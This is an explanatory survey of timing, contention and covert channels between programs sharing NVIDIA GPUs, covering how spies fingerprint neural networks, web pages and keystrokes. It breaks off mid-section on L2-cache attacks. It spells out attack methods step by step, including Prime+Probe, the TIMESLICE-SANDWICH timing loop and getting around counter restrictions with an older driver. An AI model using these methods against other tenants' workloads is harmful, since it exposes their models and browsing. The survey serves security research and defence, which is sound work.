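# Timing, contention and covert channels between workloads that share GPU hardware

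## What do two programs on one GPU share, and how can one observe the other?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out the same operation on many pieces of data at once. GPUs were first built to draw images, and now also do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. A data-centre GPU is expensive and one program often cannot keep it busy, so operators let several programs share it. Those programs may belong to customers who know nothing of each other. Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr all rent out virtual machines with a share of a GPU, according to Jin, Guo and Zhang's *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*.

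Programs on one GPU share caches, memory channels and schedulers. Memory protection stops one program from reading another's data, but it doesn't stop one from slowing another down. When one program makes heavy use of a shared resource, the other programs' work there takes longer. Someone who measures these delays carefully enough can sometimes work out what another program is doing, such as which neural network it is running or which web page it is rendering. Two people who each control a program can also send a message by having one program deliberately slow the other in a pattern.

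### The parts of a GPU

Most of the research concerns NVIDIA GPUs, so the names here are NVIDIA's. AMD and Intel build similar parts under other names.

A program that uses a GPU starts on the CPU, the computer's main processor. When it has work for the GPU, it launches a kernel, a function that many GPU threads execute at once. The threads come in blocks, and the hardware assigns each block to a streaming multiprocessor (SM), the GPU's basic compute unit. The H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has 132 SMs. Inside an SM, the threads run in groups of 32 called warps. All threads in a warp execute the same instruction together, so a warp takes as long as its slowest thread.

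Each SM has its own first-level (L1) cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. All the SMs share one L2 cache, which sits between the L1 caches and device memory, the GPU's own DRAM. An H100 may have 50 MB of L2 cache and 80 GB of device memory. A read takes longer at each successive level, so a program can tell how far away its own data were by timing a read, and much of the subject depends on this. A cache is divided into sets, each with room for a fixed number of lines (16 in the H100's L2 cache). An address determines which set its data may occupy. When a set is full, a new line displaces an old one.

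Programs use virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical ones by walking through page tables in memory. Because a walk is slow, the GPU keeps recent translations in translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). Jin and colleagues describe three levels of them. Each pair of SMs has first-level TLBs with 16 entries for data and 16 for instructions. Several pairs form a cluster, which has a second-level TLB, and a third-level TLB serves the whole GPU. The A10, which cloud companies often use for virtual desktops, has six clusters of six pairs, for a total of 72 SMs. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) reports that on the larger A100, a read that misses in the L1 cache goes to the first-level TLB, then the second, then the third, and the GPU walks the page tables only if all three miss.

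A TLB covers far more memory than a cache does. The A10's third-level TLB has 256 sets of eight entries, and each entry covers 16 neighbouring pages. With 2 MB pages, each entry covers 32 MB, and all 2,048 entries together cover 64 GB. The A10's L2 cache holds only 6 MB, so a busy program can replace everything in it and still leave many TLB entries in place.

The PCIe bus connects the GPU to the CPU and to host memory, the computer's main memory, which the GPU can read and write without the CPU copying each byte. In some servers, NVLink, which is much faster than PCIe, connects GPUs to each other.

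### Five ways to share

By default, an NVIDIA GPU runs programs in turn. The driver groups each program's queued work, and a hardware scheduler gives each group the GPU in turn for a time slice, as Kim, Lim and colleagues explain in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*. During a slice, only one context (a program's address space and state on the GPU) is active, and it has every SM to itself. The programs all use the same L2 cache and TLBs, one after another. However, the engines that copy data or decode video can follow their own schedules, according to NVIDIA's *Concepts*, so one program's copying may overlap with another's computation.

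The Multi-Process Service (MPS) is NVIDIA software that lets several programs run on one GPU at the same time. For timing purposes, it separates programs less than the default does. Its clients share the L2 cache, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware, and kernels from different clients may run on the same SM. Each client has had its own address space since the Volta generation, but NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* (2025) still recommends MPS only for cooperating processes that in effect form one application. Contention, the slowdown or displacement that occurs when two programs use the same hardware resource, can be severe under MPS. Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, found that one warp which always has another read ready can slow a matrix multiplication on the same SM of an A100 by up to 750 times. A newer option, described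 in NVIDIA's *Common Tasks*, reserves whole SMs for each client. It divides only the SMs, so the clients still share the L2 cache.

vGPU is NVIDIA's virtualisation product, which gives several virtual machines turns on one GPU. Each machine keeps a fixed portion of device memory for as long as its vGPU exists, but NVIDIA's *Overview* makes clear that the SMs and engines go to one machine at a time. Turns are long by the standards of the hardware. NVIDIA's *Changing Scheduling Behavior for Time-Sliced vGPUs and MIG-Backed, Time-Sliced vGPUs* lists a range of 1 to 30 milliseconds, with about 2.08 milliseconds in most of its examples, and that is already millions of clock cycles. What the machines have in common is what programs have in common under ordinary time slicing, above all the L2 cache and the TLBs.

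Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU's hardware into up to seven instances, each with its own SMs, L2 slices and memory channels. Programs in different instances run in parallel. According to NVIDIA (2025), each instance's path through the whole memory system is isolated. The instances still share the PCIe bus, and in the first generation they also shared the last-level TLB, as Gu, Levine and colleagues point out in *Behind Bars*. On some recent server GPUs, operators can combine MIG with time-slicing, so that several virtual machines take turns inside one instance.

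The last arrangement gives each customer a whole GPU in a server that holds several. If NVLink joins the GPUs, a program on one can read memory on another where the system permits it. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) showed by timing that, on Pascal GPUs, data read this way is cached in the L2 of the GPU that owns the memory, not the GPU that requested it. Programs on two linked GPUs can therefore share an L2 cache. Without NVLink, they still share the host computer. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a machine whose two GPUs had no direct link and had separate units for translating host addresses. They found that traffic from both GPUs still went through one memory controller.

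### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel is an unintended effect of a victim's computation from which an observer infers something secret. According to Han and Talbot, a timing side channel needs a program whose work depends on the secret, a hardware effect that makes this dependence observable, and a method for recovering the secret from the measurements.

The textbook example is AES encryption. Common GPU versions of AES look up values in a table at positions that depend on the key, and on older GPUs a warp's read took longer the more distinct cache lines its 32 threads touched. An attacker guesses one byte of the key, uses the output of each recorded encryption to compute how many lines the warp would have touched if the guess were right, and compares these counts with the measured times. Of the 256 possible guesses, only the correct one gives counts that rise and fall with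 the times. On current caches this correlation alone is no longer enough, but Han and Talbot recovered a full 128-bit key from two other effects on read time.

In the AES experiments, the attacker times the victim's kernel. An attacker on a shared GPU often cannot do that, so they time their own kernel and infer from its delays what the victim did.

A covert channel is a hidden way for a cooperating sender and receiver to pass data through a medium not meant for communication. The sender might be a malicious program that can read a secret but has no network access, and the receiver an accomplice's program on the same GPU. The two must agree on how to represent a bit and how to stay synchronized over a long stream of bits.

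The same hardware effect can often serve as both a covert channel and a side channel. In the work of Song and colleagues, a sender on one GPU writes to many pages of host memory to signal a 1 and pauses to signal a 0, and the receiver on the other GPU detects its own reads slowing down or recovering. A language model that keeps moving data to host memory while it generates text causes the same slowdown, which reveals when the model is working and for how long. A covert channel is easier to build because the sender can choose the activity that gives the strongest signal. It proves that information can cross a boundary, but measuring how much an ordinary victim leaks across that boundary requires a separate experiment.

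### Effects that need overlap and effects that last

Some effects exist only while both programs run. If one program saturates the memory channels, the other's reads slow down, but they return to normal as soon as the first program stops. Other effects remain after the program that caused them stops. A line displaced from the L2 cache or an entry displaced from the TLB stays out until it is loaded again.

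Jin and colleagues call these channels stateless and stateful. Under vGPU, kernels from two virtual machines never run at the same time, so they cannot contend for bandwidth. The researchers therefore targeted the caches and TLBs, whose contents survive the switch from one virtual machine to the next.

| Arrangement | Effects of simultaneous use | Effects that persist |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | None on the SMs; copying may overlap with computation | L2 cache and TLB contents |
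| MPS | SM units, caches, memory bandwidth | Cache and TLB contents |
| vGPU (time-sliced) | None between kernels | L2 cache and TLB contents |
| MIG | Resources outside the partition, such as the PCIe bus | None from L2 displacement; last-level TLB in the first generation |
| Separate GPUs | Host memory controller, links | L2 cache of a GPU whose memory others read over NVLink |

When two programs take turns on a GPU, one can also observe the other by measuring how long it waits for its turn. That wait depends on how much of each time slice the other program used. Kim and colleagues built an attack on this measurement alone, with a kernel that just counted through an empty loop.

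### Prime+Probe on a toy cache

Prime+Probe is the standard way to read a persistent effect. The attacker fills part of a cache or TLB, waits, then times its own accesses to see which entries the victim displaced.

A hypothetical cache has four sets, numbered 0 to 3, each with room for two lines. Memory line n goes to set n mod 4, so lines 2, 6, 10 and 14 share the two places in set 2. When a set is full, a new line replaces the one that has gone unused longest. A read takes 200 cycles if the line is in the cache and 500 if it has to come from memory. The attacker owns lines 0 to 7. The victim keeps a four-entry table in lines 12 to 15 and reads the entry that matches a secret digit between 0 and 3.

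1. Prime: the attacker reads lines 0 to 7 in order. They fill the cache, and set 2 now holds lines 2 and 6.
2. Wait: the victim's digit is 2, so the victim reads line 14. Set 2 is full, and line 14 displaces line 2.
3. Probe: the attacker reads the eight lines again, in reverse order, and adds up the time for each set. Sets 0, 1 and 3 take 400 cycles each. Set 2 takes 700, because line 2 has to come from memory. The victim used set 2, so the digit is 2.

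Reading the lines in reverse order keeps one displaced line from looking like two. If the attacker had read line 2 first, loading it would have displaced line 6, the next read would also have missed, and set 2 would have taken 1,000 cycles. Jin and colleagues probed the eight-entry sets of the third-level TLB backwards for this reason. Their probing time rose roughly in proportion to the number of entries the victim had displaced, which gave them a count from zero to eight for each set, whereas a plain probe shows only whether any entry was displaced.

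The attacker can tell only that the set was accessed. It would have measured the same 700 cycles if the victim had read line 10 for an unrelated purpose, or if a third program had accessed the set. On real GPUs, a hash function assigns addresses to sets, so the attacker has to work out that function or find conflicting addresses by trial. To observe the third-level TLB, the attacker must first clear the two smaller levels, or the probing reads never reach the third. The attacker's own threads can also displace one another's entries. The technique doesn't work where attacker and victim share no sets, as with the L2 cache under MIG.

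### Clocks, counters and software interfaces

*Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) explored three sources of measurement on shared GPUs: time, performance counters and the memory allocation interface.

Clocks are the hardest to remove because ordinary programs need them. Each SM has a cycle counter that any kernel can read and that is precise enough to measure very small effects. Han and Talbot found that when threads of a warp need different words from the same bank of an SM's on-chip memory, each additional word usually adds exactly two cycles. Song and colleagues used a global timer that runs for the whole GPU. Kim and colleagues could not rely on the cycle counter because on Ada Lovelace GPUs it stops while another program has its time slice. They instead used event functions from CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, which record timestamps before and after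 a kernel with half-microsecond resolution, so the measured time includes time spent waiting.

A performance counter is a hardware register that counts events such as cache requests or bytes sent over a link. NVIDIA offers these counters to help developers diagnose slow programs, but its drivers now reserve them for administrators by default. Software interfaces give less detailed information. For example, a program can check how much device memory is free, and if it checks often enough, each drop shows when another program allocated memory and how much.

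### How researchers grade a channel

Covert channels make errors, and a fast channel with many errors may carry less than a slow one with few. To compare them, researchers often report the channel capacity, the rate of reliable transmission. For a raw rate of R bits per second and a share e of wrong bits,

C = R(1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

H(e) is the binary entropy of the error rate, the uncertainty that remains about each bit after it arrives. If a channel sends 10,000 bit/s and gets 5% of them wrong, H(0.05) is about 0.286 and the capacity is about 7,140 bit/s. The loss is much larger than 5% because the receiver does not know which bits are wrong, and finding them takes extra bits. At an error rate of 50%, the received bits are unrelated to the sent bits and the capacity is zero. If the sender doubled the rate to 20,000 bit/s and the error rate rose to 20%,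 the capacity would fall to about 5,560 bit/s. The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely for ones and zeros. The capacity is an upper limit for error-correcting codes, so a working file transfer would be slower.

Side-channel attacks often take the form of fingerprinting: identifying which of a set of known models, programs or web pages produced a measured trace. The attacker first records traces from every candidate and trains a classifier on them, then feeds it a trace from the victim. Precision for a candidate is the share of traces given that label that really belong to it. Recall is the share of that candidate's traces that receive the right label. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

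F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 100 test traces come from model A and the classifier labels 90 traces as A, 72 of them correctly, then precision is 72/90, or 80%, recall is 72%, and F1 is about 76%. With many candidates, researchers such as Gu and colleagues compute the score for each one and average the results. Random guessing among 20 equally common candidates is right about 5% of the time, so even a modest score can mean a real leak. But the classifier can only choose from its list of candidates, so it will mislabel anything else the victim runs.

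### The usual attacker

The attacker in this literature is an ordinary customer. In Jin and colleagues' work, the attacker controls only a virtual machine on the same physical GPU as the victim, and the attack assumes no software flaw. Gu and colleagues place attacker and victim in different MIG instances of one GPU, where each can launch kernels and read a clock. In Song and colleagues' work, the attacker uses a separate GPU in the same server, has no administrator rights, performance counters or access to the victim's data, and never sends requests to the victim's model. In all three cases the hardware and drivers work as designed, so there is no bug to patch.

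The model also assumes that the attacker is already on the victim's machine, which takes separate work to arrange in a large cloud. For fingerprinting, the attacker also needs time beforehand to record the candidates, preferably on the same type of hardware as the victim's.

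## What did performance counters reveal about a neighbour's neural network?

The earliest attacks on a neighbour's neural network relied on performance counters. In 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues used them to work out how many neurons a network's input layer had. By 2023, researchers using NVIDIA's profiling tool could identify a network's whole architecture, meaning the types and sizes of its layers and how they connect. These results are now of historical interest because the GPUs are several generations old, the networks were small, and NVIDIA has since restricted access to the counters. But both these attacks and later ones that use only a clock work because a network's structure determines how heavily it uses each part of the GPU.

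### Why layers leave different counts

A neural network runs on a GPU as a long series of kernels, with one or more for each layer. Different types of layer need different mixtures of arithmetic and memory traffic. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input, and each pair has its own weight (a number learned in training). To process one example, the GPU reads every weight and uses it once. A convolutional layer applies a small set of weights across an image, so it does a lot of arithmetic on the little data it reads. For example, a 3×3 convolution from 64 channels to 64 has 36,864 weights. On an image of 56×56 positions, it uses each weight 3,136 times, for about 116 million multiplications. A fully connected layer with the same number of weights needs only 36,864 multiplications. Activation layers, which apply a simple function to each number, do little except read and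 write memory.

The size of a layer matters too. Suppose a victim runs one of two fully connected layers, each with 1,024 inputs. The narrow layer has 256 outputs and the wide one has 768. At four bytes per weight, the narrow layer reads 1,024 × 256 × 4 bytes, or 1 MB, and the wide layer reads 3 MB.

The attacker's program, usually called the spy, takes turns with the victim on a GPU with a 4 MB L2 cache. The spy uses Prime+Probe on the whole cache, as in the toy example above, and the victim runs one layer between the prime and probe steps. The spy uses a performance counter instead of timing its reads. The counter goes up by one for every 32 bytes the spy has to fetch from device memory.

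| Victim's layer | Weights | Spy's data displaced | Spy's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 inputs, 256 outputs | 262,144 | 1 MB | 32,768 |
| 1,024 inputs, 768 outputs | 786,432 | 3 MB | 98,304 |

The spy learns the width from its own cache misses, without reading any of the victim's data or counters. However, a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs would produce the same count as the narrow layer, because both have 262,144 weights. The count also cannot exceed 131,072 misses, which the spy reaches with any layer that has 1,024 inputs and at least 1,024 outputs, because such a layer displaces all 4 MB. To tell layers with the same count apart, an attacker needs other counters, or readings taken often enough to show how long each layer runs.

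### The input-layer experiment

An NVIDIA GPU lets a program read performance counters only for its own kernels. Naghibijouybari and colleagues therefore wrote a spy program whose performance would drop whenever the victim was busy. They ran both programs simultaneously under MPS and placed at least one block of the spy's threads on every SM. Different warps of the spy used different resources, such as cache sets, arithmetic units and device memory. The spy launched several hundred short kernels in a row, enough to span one whole victim kernel, and read its counters after each.

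The victim program, from a collection of GPU benchmarks called Rodinia, ran back-propagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights in training. The researchers varied the size of the input layer between 64 and 65,536 neurons and recorded ten runs at each size. They reduced each series of counter readings to a few statistics, including its mean, its slope and how lopsided its distribution was, and trained three kinds of classifier on them. The best classifier compared each new series with the three most similar ones in the training data. It identified the input layer's size with a precision of 88.6% and an F1 score of 86.6%.

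The most useful counters recorded reads and writes to device memory, cache throughput, cache misses, and stalls in issuing instructions. Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2019) had expected the cache and memory counters to matter most, as they explain in *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs*, a longer version of the work. Stalls helped because they reflect contention for both memory and arithmetic units.

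This was a much smaller result than stealing a model, because the spy recovered only one number and the attacker already knew which program the victim was running. The paper gives the range of sizes but not how many there were, so the score can't be compared with random guessing. The researchers confirmed the weaknesses on three generations of NVIDIA GPU but reported figures only for the GeForce GTX 745, a desktop card. In 2019 they called the attack a proof of concept and expected the same principles to work on other models.

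They chose counters partly because they considered Prime+Probe virtually impossible on a GPU's data caches. Thousands of threads shared small caches, so a spy could hardly tell which thread had displaced a given line. Jin and colleagues later made Prime+Probe work on another part of the GPU, the third-level TLB.

### Web pages and keystrokes

The same 2018 work included attacks on web browsers. A browser allocates GPU memory as it draws a page, and the amounts depend on the number and size of the page's objects. One spy program recorded these allocations by checking the amount of free device memory about 16,000 times a second. A classifier then identified the front pages of 200 popular websites with a precision of 90.4%.

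That figure depended on a Chrome setting, off by default, that makes the GPU convert page descriptions into pixels. With the default setting, precision fell to 59%. Browser window size also mattered. In 2018 Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported that a classifier trained on full-screen pages still reached 82% and 63% accuracy with two smaller windows. In their 2019 tests, which covered 100 websites and more window sizes, precision fell below 10%. They then estimated the window size from the allocations and used a classifier trained for that size, which raised the F1 score to at least 92% at every size they tried.

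The spy could also time a user's typing. While Facebook's login box waited for input, the browser redrew it about every 600 milliseconds, probably because of the blinking cursor. Each keystroke immediately caused an extra redraw, which the spy detected as a 1 MB allocation. After a correction for a constant delay, its measurements of the time between keystrokes had an average error under 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.1%, or about 6 milliseconds. From these intervals, an attacker can learn how many characters a password has and get some information about which keys the user pressed, but the researchers did not go on to recover passwords.

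Another spy program, written in CUDA, identified web pages from performance counters. CUDA kernels did not run at the same time as graphics work on these GPUs, but short kernels could run between frames, and their counters showed what the browser had displaced from the texture cache. Precision was 93.0% on the same 200 websites, and about 91% with Chrome's default setting.

Although the 2018 paper also names timing as a source of leakage, its finished attacks all used memory allocations or counters.

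### Leaky DNN and the cost of a context switch

The input-layer experiment needed MPS, but in 2019 Naghibijouybari and colleagues also tried ordinary time slicing. The victim ran several kernels one after another, while the spy launched many very short ones. The spy's counters still varied with the parameters of the victim's model. Each context switch, the change from one program to the other, added overhead to the kernel that ran next, mostly in the cache and memory counters.

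*Leaky DNN*, published by Wei and colleagues in 2020, turned this cost into an attack on a network's structure. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey of GPU security, the spy and the victim were in different virtual machines that shared a GPU in fine-grained time slices. The attack works like this:

1. The spy runs a short kernel that brings its own data into the cache, and its turn ends.
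2. The victim runs part of a layer. The layer's weights and intermediate results displace some of the spy's data.
3. The GPU switches back to the spy, which has to fetch the missing data again. Its counters record the extra memory traffic.
4. The programs keep alternating, and the spy builds up a series of readings. Each one reflects what the victim did in the turn before.
5. A sequence model, a neural network that interprets each reading in the light of those around it, turns the series into a list of layers and their hyperparameters. These are design choices such as the number of neurons in a layer or the size of a convolution's filter.

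Context matters in the last step because a large layer may last several turns, and a single reading may fit more than one kind of layer. Networks tend to repeat common patterns, such as a convolution followed by an activation, so a clear reading can help to interpret an unclear one next to it.

Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe the attack in terms of delays around context switches instead of counters. The two descriptions are consistent, because having to fetch data again increases both the spy's miss count and its running time. An attacker who can't read the counters may therefore still be able to measure part of the effect.

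*Leaky DNN* recovered far more than the 2018 spy did, but it had a narrower target. As Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues (2023) point out in *InferNet*, it attacked networks during training. Training suits this method because the network goes through the same layers for every batch of data, whereas a single use of a finished network may be over in a few turns. Anwar and colleagues also consider such attacks fragile because they need the order of events. Noise from other programs can spoil the trace, and a defender can disturb it by running kernels in a random order.

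### EZClone and profiles without order

In *EZClone*, O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2023) found that the order of events isn't always necessary. They used nvprof, an NVIDIA tool for finding where a program spends its time. In its aggregate mode, nvprof lists each kernel by name, with the number of calls and the total, average, shortest and longest running times. It also summarises memory operations and readings such as clock speed, but it does not record the order in which the kernels ran.

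Kernel names alone reveal a lot about a network, because NVIDIA's libraries contain many versions of the same operation, each tuned for particular sizes. A 3×3 convolution, for example, may call a different kernel from a 5×5 one. When Anwar and colleagues profiled GoogLeNet, an image classifier, a kernel for small convolutions took the largest share of GPU time, about 32%. Kernels for multiplying large matrices were much more prominent in RoBERTa, a language model.

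The EZClone experiment covered all 36 image-recognition architectures that PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, offered when the project began. The researchers recorded 50 profiles of each on a Quadro RTX 8000, a workstation GPU. Every profile covered ten runs of the network on an input of zeros, with no other process on the GPU. They trained classifiers on 38 profiles per architecture and tested them on the other 12. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, identified every test profile correctly.

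It needed only three measurements to do so: total time in a kernel that compares numbers, average time per call of a normalisation kernel, and total time in a convolution kernel. With the 25 best measurements, most of the classifiers needed just one training profile per architecture. Each profile took about 45 seconds, so an attacker could collect one for each of the 36 architectures in under half an hour.

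The random forest also identified all 36 when the victim's networks had different weights and sorted images into 10 classes instead of 1,000. Replacing the final layer changes few kernels, and most kernels do the same work whatever the weights are. Pruning sets a network's least important weights to zero to save computation. The random forest still made no mistakes when half of each network was pruned, because PyTorch carried out the multiplications by zero anyway. Software that skipped those multiplications would change the profile, so pruning might still work as a disguise with such software.

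Unlike the other attacks, EZClone assumes that the attacker has the victim's network as an executable file, runs it on a GPU they control, and profiles it with administrator rights. They can't read the source code, but they choose the input and decide when the program runs. This could happen when a company sells a model as a program for customers to install. EZClone is not an attack on a neighbour, and the experiment didn't test whether a spy could get such a clean profile from contention. The attack also requires the victim's architecture to be on the attacker's list of candidates. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues contrast this with methods such as *Leaky DNN*, which rebuild a network layer by layer. Those methods can handle an architecture that nobody has profiled, but they have trouble with unusual layers and connections, and their results may be only approximate.

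*InferNet*, an extended version of the project revised in 2026, reports 100% accuracy on 90 networks, including versions of BERT, GPT and Gemma. The 90 include 24 networks counted twice, once in PyTorch and once in TensorFlow, so there are 66 distinct architectures. The three most useful measurements changed with the larger set, so the three in the EZClone experiment were specific to its list of candidates. Two of the new three came from a single matrix-multiplication kernel.

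Accuracy fell sharply when the attacker trained the classifier on a different GPU or framework from the victim's. The best classifier identified 74.6% of architectures on a Quadro RTX 8000 after training on profiles from a Tesla T4, and 71.4% in the other direction. Both GPUs belong to the same generation, so the drop might be larger with a newer one. The random forest, which was perfect on a single GPU, scored below 46% in both directions. Accuracy across frameworks was lower still, at 64.1% at best, because PyTorch and TensorFlow use largely different kernels. Classifiers often still recognised the network's family, such as ResNet. The random forest returned to 100% when trained on profiles from both frameworks, so an attacker with time to prepare can overcome this difficulty.

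### NVIDIA's restriction and its limits

Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publication and understood that the company would let administrators block ordinary programs from reading the counters. By the time of the 2019 paper, NVIDIA had published a security advisory and applied for an entry, CVE-2018-6260, in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Its drivers later restricted the counters to administrators by default.

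The restriction prevents a spy without administrator rights from reading even its own counters. It does not remove the contention, and attacks that don't rely on the counters still work.

| Attack | What the attacker reads | Does the restriction stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input-layer size | Counters for the spy's kernels | Yes |
| Web pages, from a CUDA spy | Counters for the spy's kernels | Yes |
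| *Leaky DNN* | Counters for the spy's kernels | Yes |
| Web pages and keystrokes, from memory allocations | Amount of free device memory | No |
| EZClone | Profile of the victim's program | No, if the attacker administers the machine |

For the memory interface, the 2018 paper proposed rounding the reported amount of free memory and limiting how often a program could query it. In a test with 50 websites, the classifier still had a precision of about 40% when queries were limited to two a second. Rounding to 8 MB reduced this to about 7%. Combining rounding to 4 MB with a query limit reduced it to almost 4%, close to the 2% expected from guessing. The researchers thought similar limits would work for counters but did not test them.

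Some systems still let ordinary users profile programs. An administrator may lift the restriction on profiling so that developers can tune their code. Anwar and colleagues write that cloud platforms don't enforce the restriction uniformly, and that some containers still include old versions of NVIDIA's tools. An old tool alone should not bypass the restriction, because the driver enforces it and a container normally uses the host's driver. The more serious cases are hosts where the driver is outdated or the restriction has been deliberately lifted.

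In 2019, Naghibijouybari and colleagues noted that ordinary programs could also read counters on Intel's integrated graphics and Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs. Intel's counters included stall times and memory throughput, which another program's work can affect. The section on spying between linked GPUs covers counters for NVLink traffic. Even where every counter is unavailable, a spy that takes turns with its victim can still use a clock to measure how long the victim's turns last.

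## What leaks when programs or virtual machines take turns on a GPU?

When two programs take turns on a GPU, an attacker who runs one of them can learn about the other by measuring how long its turns last or by checking which of the attacker's cache lines or TLB entries it displaced. Neither method needs performance counters. Researchers have used these methods to identify web pages, letters typed on an on-screen keyboard, and neural networks being trained.

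### A timed kernel instead of counters

In 2019, *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization*, by Liu, Wei and colleagues, described an attack between two virtual machines that shared an Intel HD530, a small GPU built into a desktop processor. Neither machine could read the GPU's counters, so the attacker's machine repeatedly ran a tiny kernel and timed each run. The kernel read a number from a random place in memory, squared it and wrote it back. It took longer when the victim used the GPU heavily.

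The researchers recorded 1,000 sequences of 1,000 timings for each victim activity. They trained classifiers on statistics of each sequence, such as its mean and how lopsided its distribution was. The best classifiers distinguished an idle desktop, a 4K YouTube video and a game with an F1 score of 0.95. Two classifiers also made no mistakes in identifying which of five image-recognition networks the victim was using. The list of networks was short, and the GPU had room for only two virtual machines, so no third one could add noise.

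Liu and colleagues attributed the delays to contention for memory and arithmetic units. But they write that Intel's virtualisation gives the whole GPU to one virtual machine at a time, so the kernel may have spent much of the extra time waiting for its turn. The experiment did not separate the effect of waiting from that of contention.

### How to measure a neighbour's turn

Kim and colleagues isolated the waiting time by using a kernel with a single thread that counts through an empty loop. The kernel hardly uses memory, so a neighbour can delay it only by making it wait.

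They first needed to know how long a time slice can last, which NVIDIA has not fully documented. On an RTX 3080, a gaming card from 2020, they ran loops of different lengths alongside a program that multiplied matrices in kernels of about 1.8 milliseconds. Loops of up to 2.0 ms took no longer than on an idle GPU. Starting at 2.1 ms, loops took about 2 ms longer, and the delay grew again at loop lengths of about 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 ms. The scheduler was evidently stopping the loop after about 2.1 ms and running the other program. The RTX 2080 Ti and RTX 4090 had the same limit.

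This limit is only a maximum. A program that runs out of work gives up the GPU early, so the length of its turn shows how much work it had. The attack, called TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, uses a loop of 2.5 ms, which is just long enough for one interruption. Suppose the victim has a kernel that needs 0.5 ms:

1. The attacker records a timestamp and starts the loop, which runs for 2.1 ms until its slice ends.
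2. The victim's kernel runs for 0.5 ms and finishes.
3. The loop runs for its remaining 0.4 ms, and the attacker records a second timestamp.

The timestamps are about 3.2 ms apart. The loop accounts for 2.5 ms of this and measurement overhead for about 0.2 ms. The attacker knows both figures from earlier runs, so they subtract 2.7 ms and get the 0.5 ms that the victim used.

| Victim's kernel | Victim's turns | Attacker's measurement |
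|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | One of 0.5 ms | 3.2 ms |
| 1.5 ms | One of 1.5 ms | 4.2 ms |
| 3.0 ms | One of 2.1 ms and one of 0.9 ms | 4.8 ms or 3.6 ms |

One measurement isn't enough, because a reading of 3.6 ms (last row) could come from the end of a long kernel or a short kernel of 0.9 ms. The attacker therefore repeats the loop thousands of times and looks for patterns. A longer loop would make the readings harder to interpret. For example, a 4.5 ms loop spans two of the victim's turns and reveals only their total length.

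The earlier attack in *Leaky DNN* also relied on programs taking turns on the GPU, but its spy program needed access to performance counters. According to Kim and colleagues, the spy got around NVIDIA's restriction on these counters by installing an older driver in its own virtual machine. TIMESLICE-SANDWICH works with a current driver and ordinary user rights.

### Identifying a network in training

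Kim and colleagues tried the attack on 20 image-recognition networks from three families while a victim trained them. Some of the networks were very similar. VGG-13 has only two more layers than VGG-11, but its pattern of turns was visibly longer. Four versions of ShuffleNet have the same number of layers but different numbers of filters. Their patterns were similar in overall length, but the individual turns differed in length.

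For each network, the researchers recorded 100 training passes through 4,000 images. They used these to train an LSTM, a neural network that interprets sequences, and tested it on 50 more passes. Averaged over the three GPUs, the F1 score was 94.80% when the victim used the same images as the attacker and 94.00% when the victim used different ones. Random guessing would be right about 5% of the time. The images made little difference, so an attacker doesn't need the victim's training data.

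Other programs on the GPU are a bigger problem for the attacker. On the RTX 4090, the researchers ran one, two or three copies of a benchmark program in the background. They varied the number of copies both when they trained the classifier and when they tested it. The F1 scores were:

| Copies during classifier training | One copy during attack | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86.99% | 75.39% | 50.16% |
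| Two | 69.47% | 82.82% | 70.84% |
| Three | 61.88% | 78.28% | 87.82% |

A mismatch in the number of background programs between the two phases reduced accuracy more than the noise itself did. With three copies in both phases, the score was slightly higher than with one copy in both. An attacker who expected one background program but faced three was right only about half the time, which is still ten times better than guessing. Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could check the number of active programs with nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's monitoring tool, and adapt, but they did not test this. All the noise came from copies of one program, and a changing mixture of other customers' work might be harder to prepare for.

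### Web pages and the limits of MPS

The same loop can identify web pages, because Chrome uses the GPU to draw them. Google's home page produced a burst of activity as it loaded and then a small regular pattern from the blinking text cursor. Microsoft's page produced two more bursts later, when it loaded new images. A video on TikTok's page kept the GPU busy throughout.

Kim and colleagues tested 200 popular websites. Their classifier's first choice was correct for 92.11% of traces under ordinary time slicing and 93.56% with MPS switched on, an average of 92.84%. The correct site was among the first three choices about 97% of the time.

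MPS lets programs run at the same time instead of taking turns, but it doesn't protect a browser from the attack because it works only for CUDA programs. Chrome draws pages through graphics interfaces such as OpenGL, which cannot use MPS, so the GPU still alternates between the browser and the MPS programs, including the attacker's loop. When the victim was a CUDA program under MPS, it no longer took turns with the attacker, and the delays disappeared. The researchers ran the neural-network experiments only under ordinary time slicing, because training already keeps a GPU busy and has little need for MPS. Those results therefore don't apply to a victim who shares MPS with the attacker.

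The website figures may also be higher than an attacker would achieve some time after training. The researchers shuffled all their traces before dividing them into training and test sets, so both sets covered the same period. Websites change, so a classifier may not recognise a site's front page a week after training.

### Reading the L2 cache without a timer

The victim's turn also changes the contents of the L2 cache. In *Invalidate+Compare*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that recent NVIDIA GPUs empty their L1 caches at every context switch but leave the L2 cache as it is. An attacker can therefore use Prime+Probe on the L2 cache.

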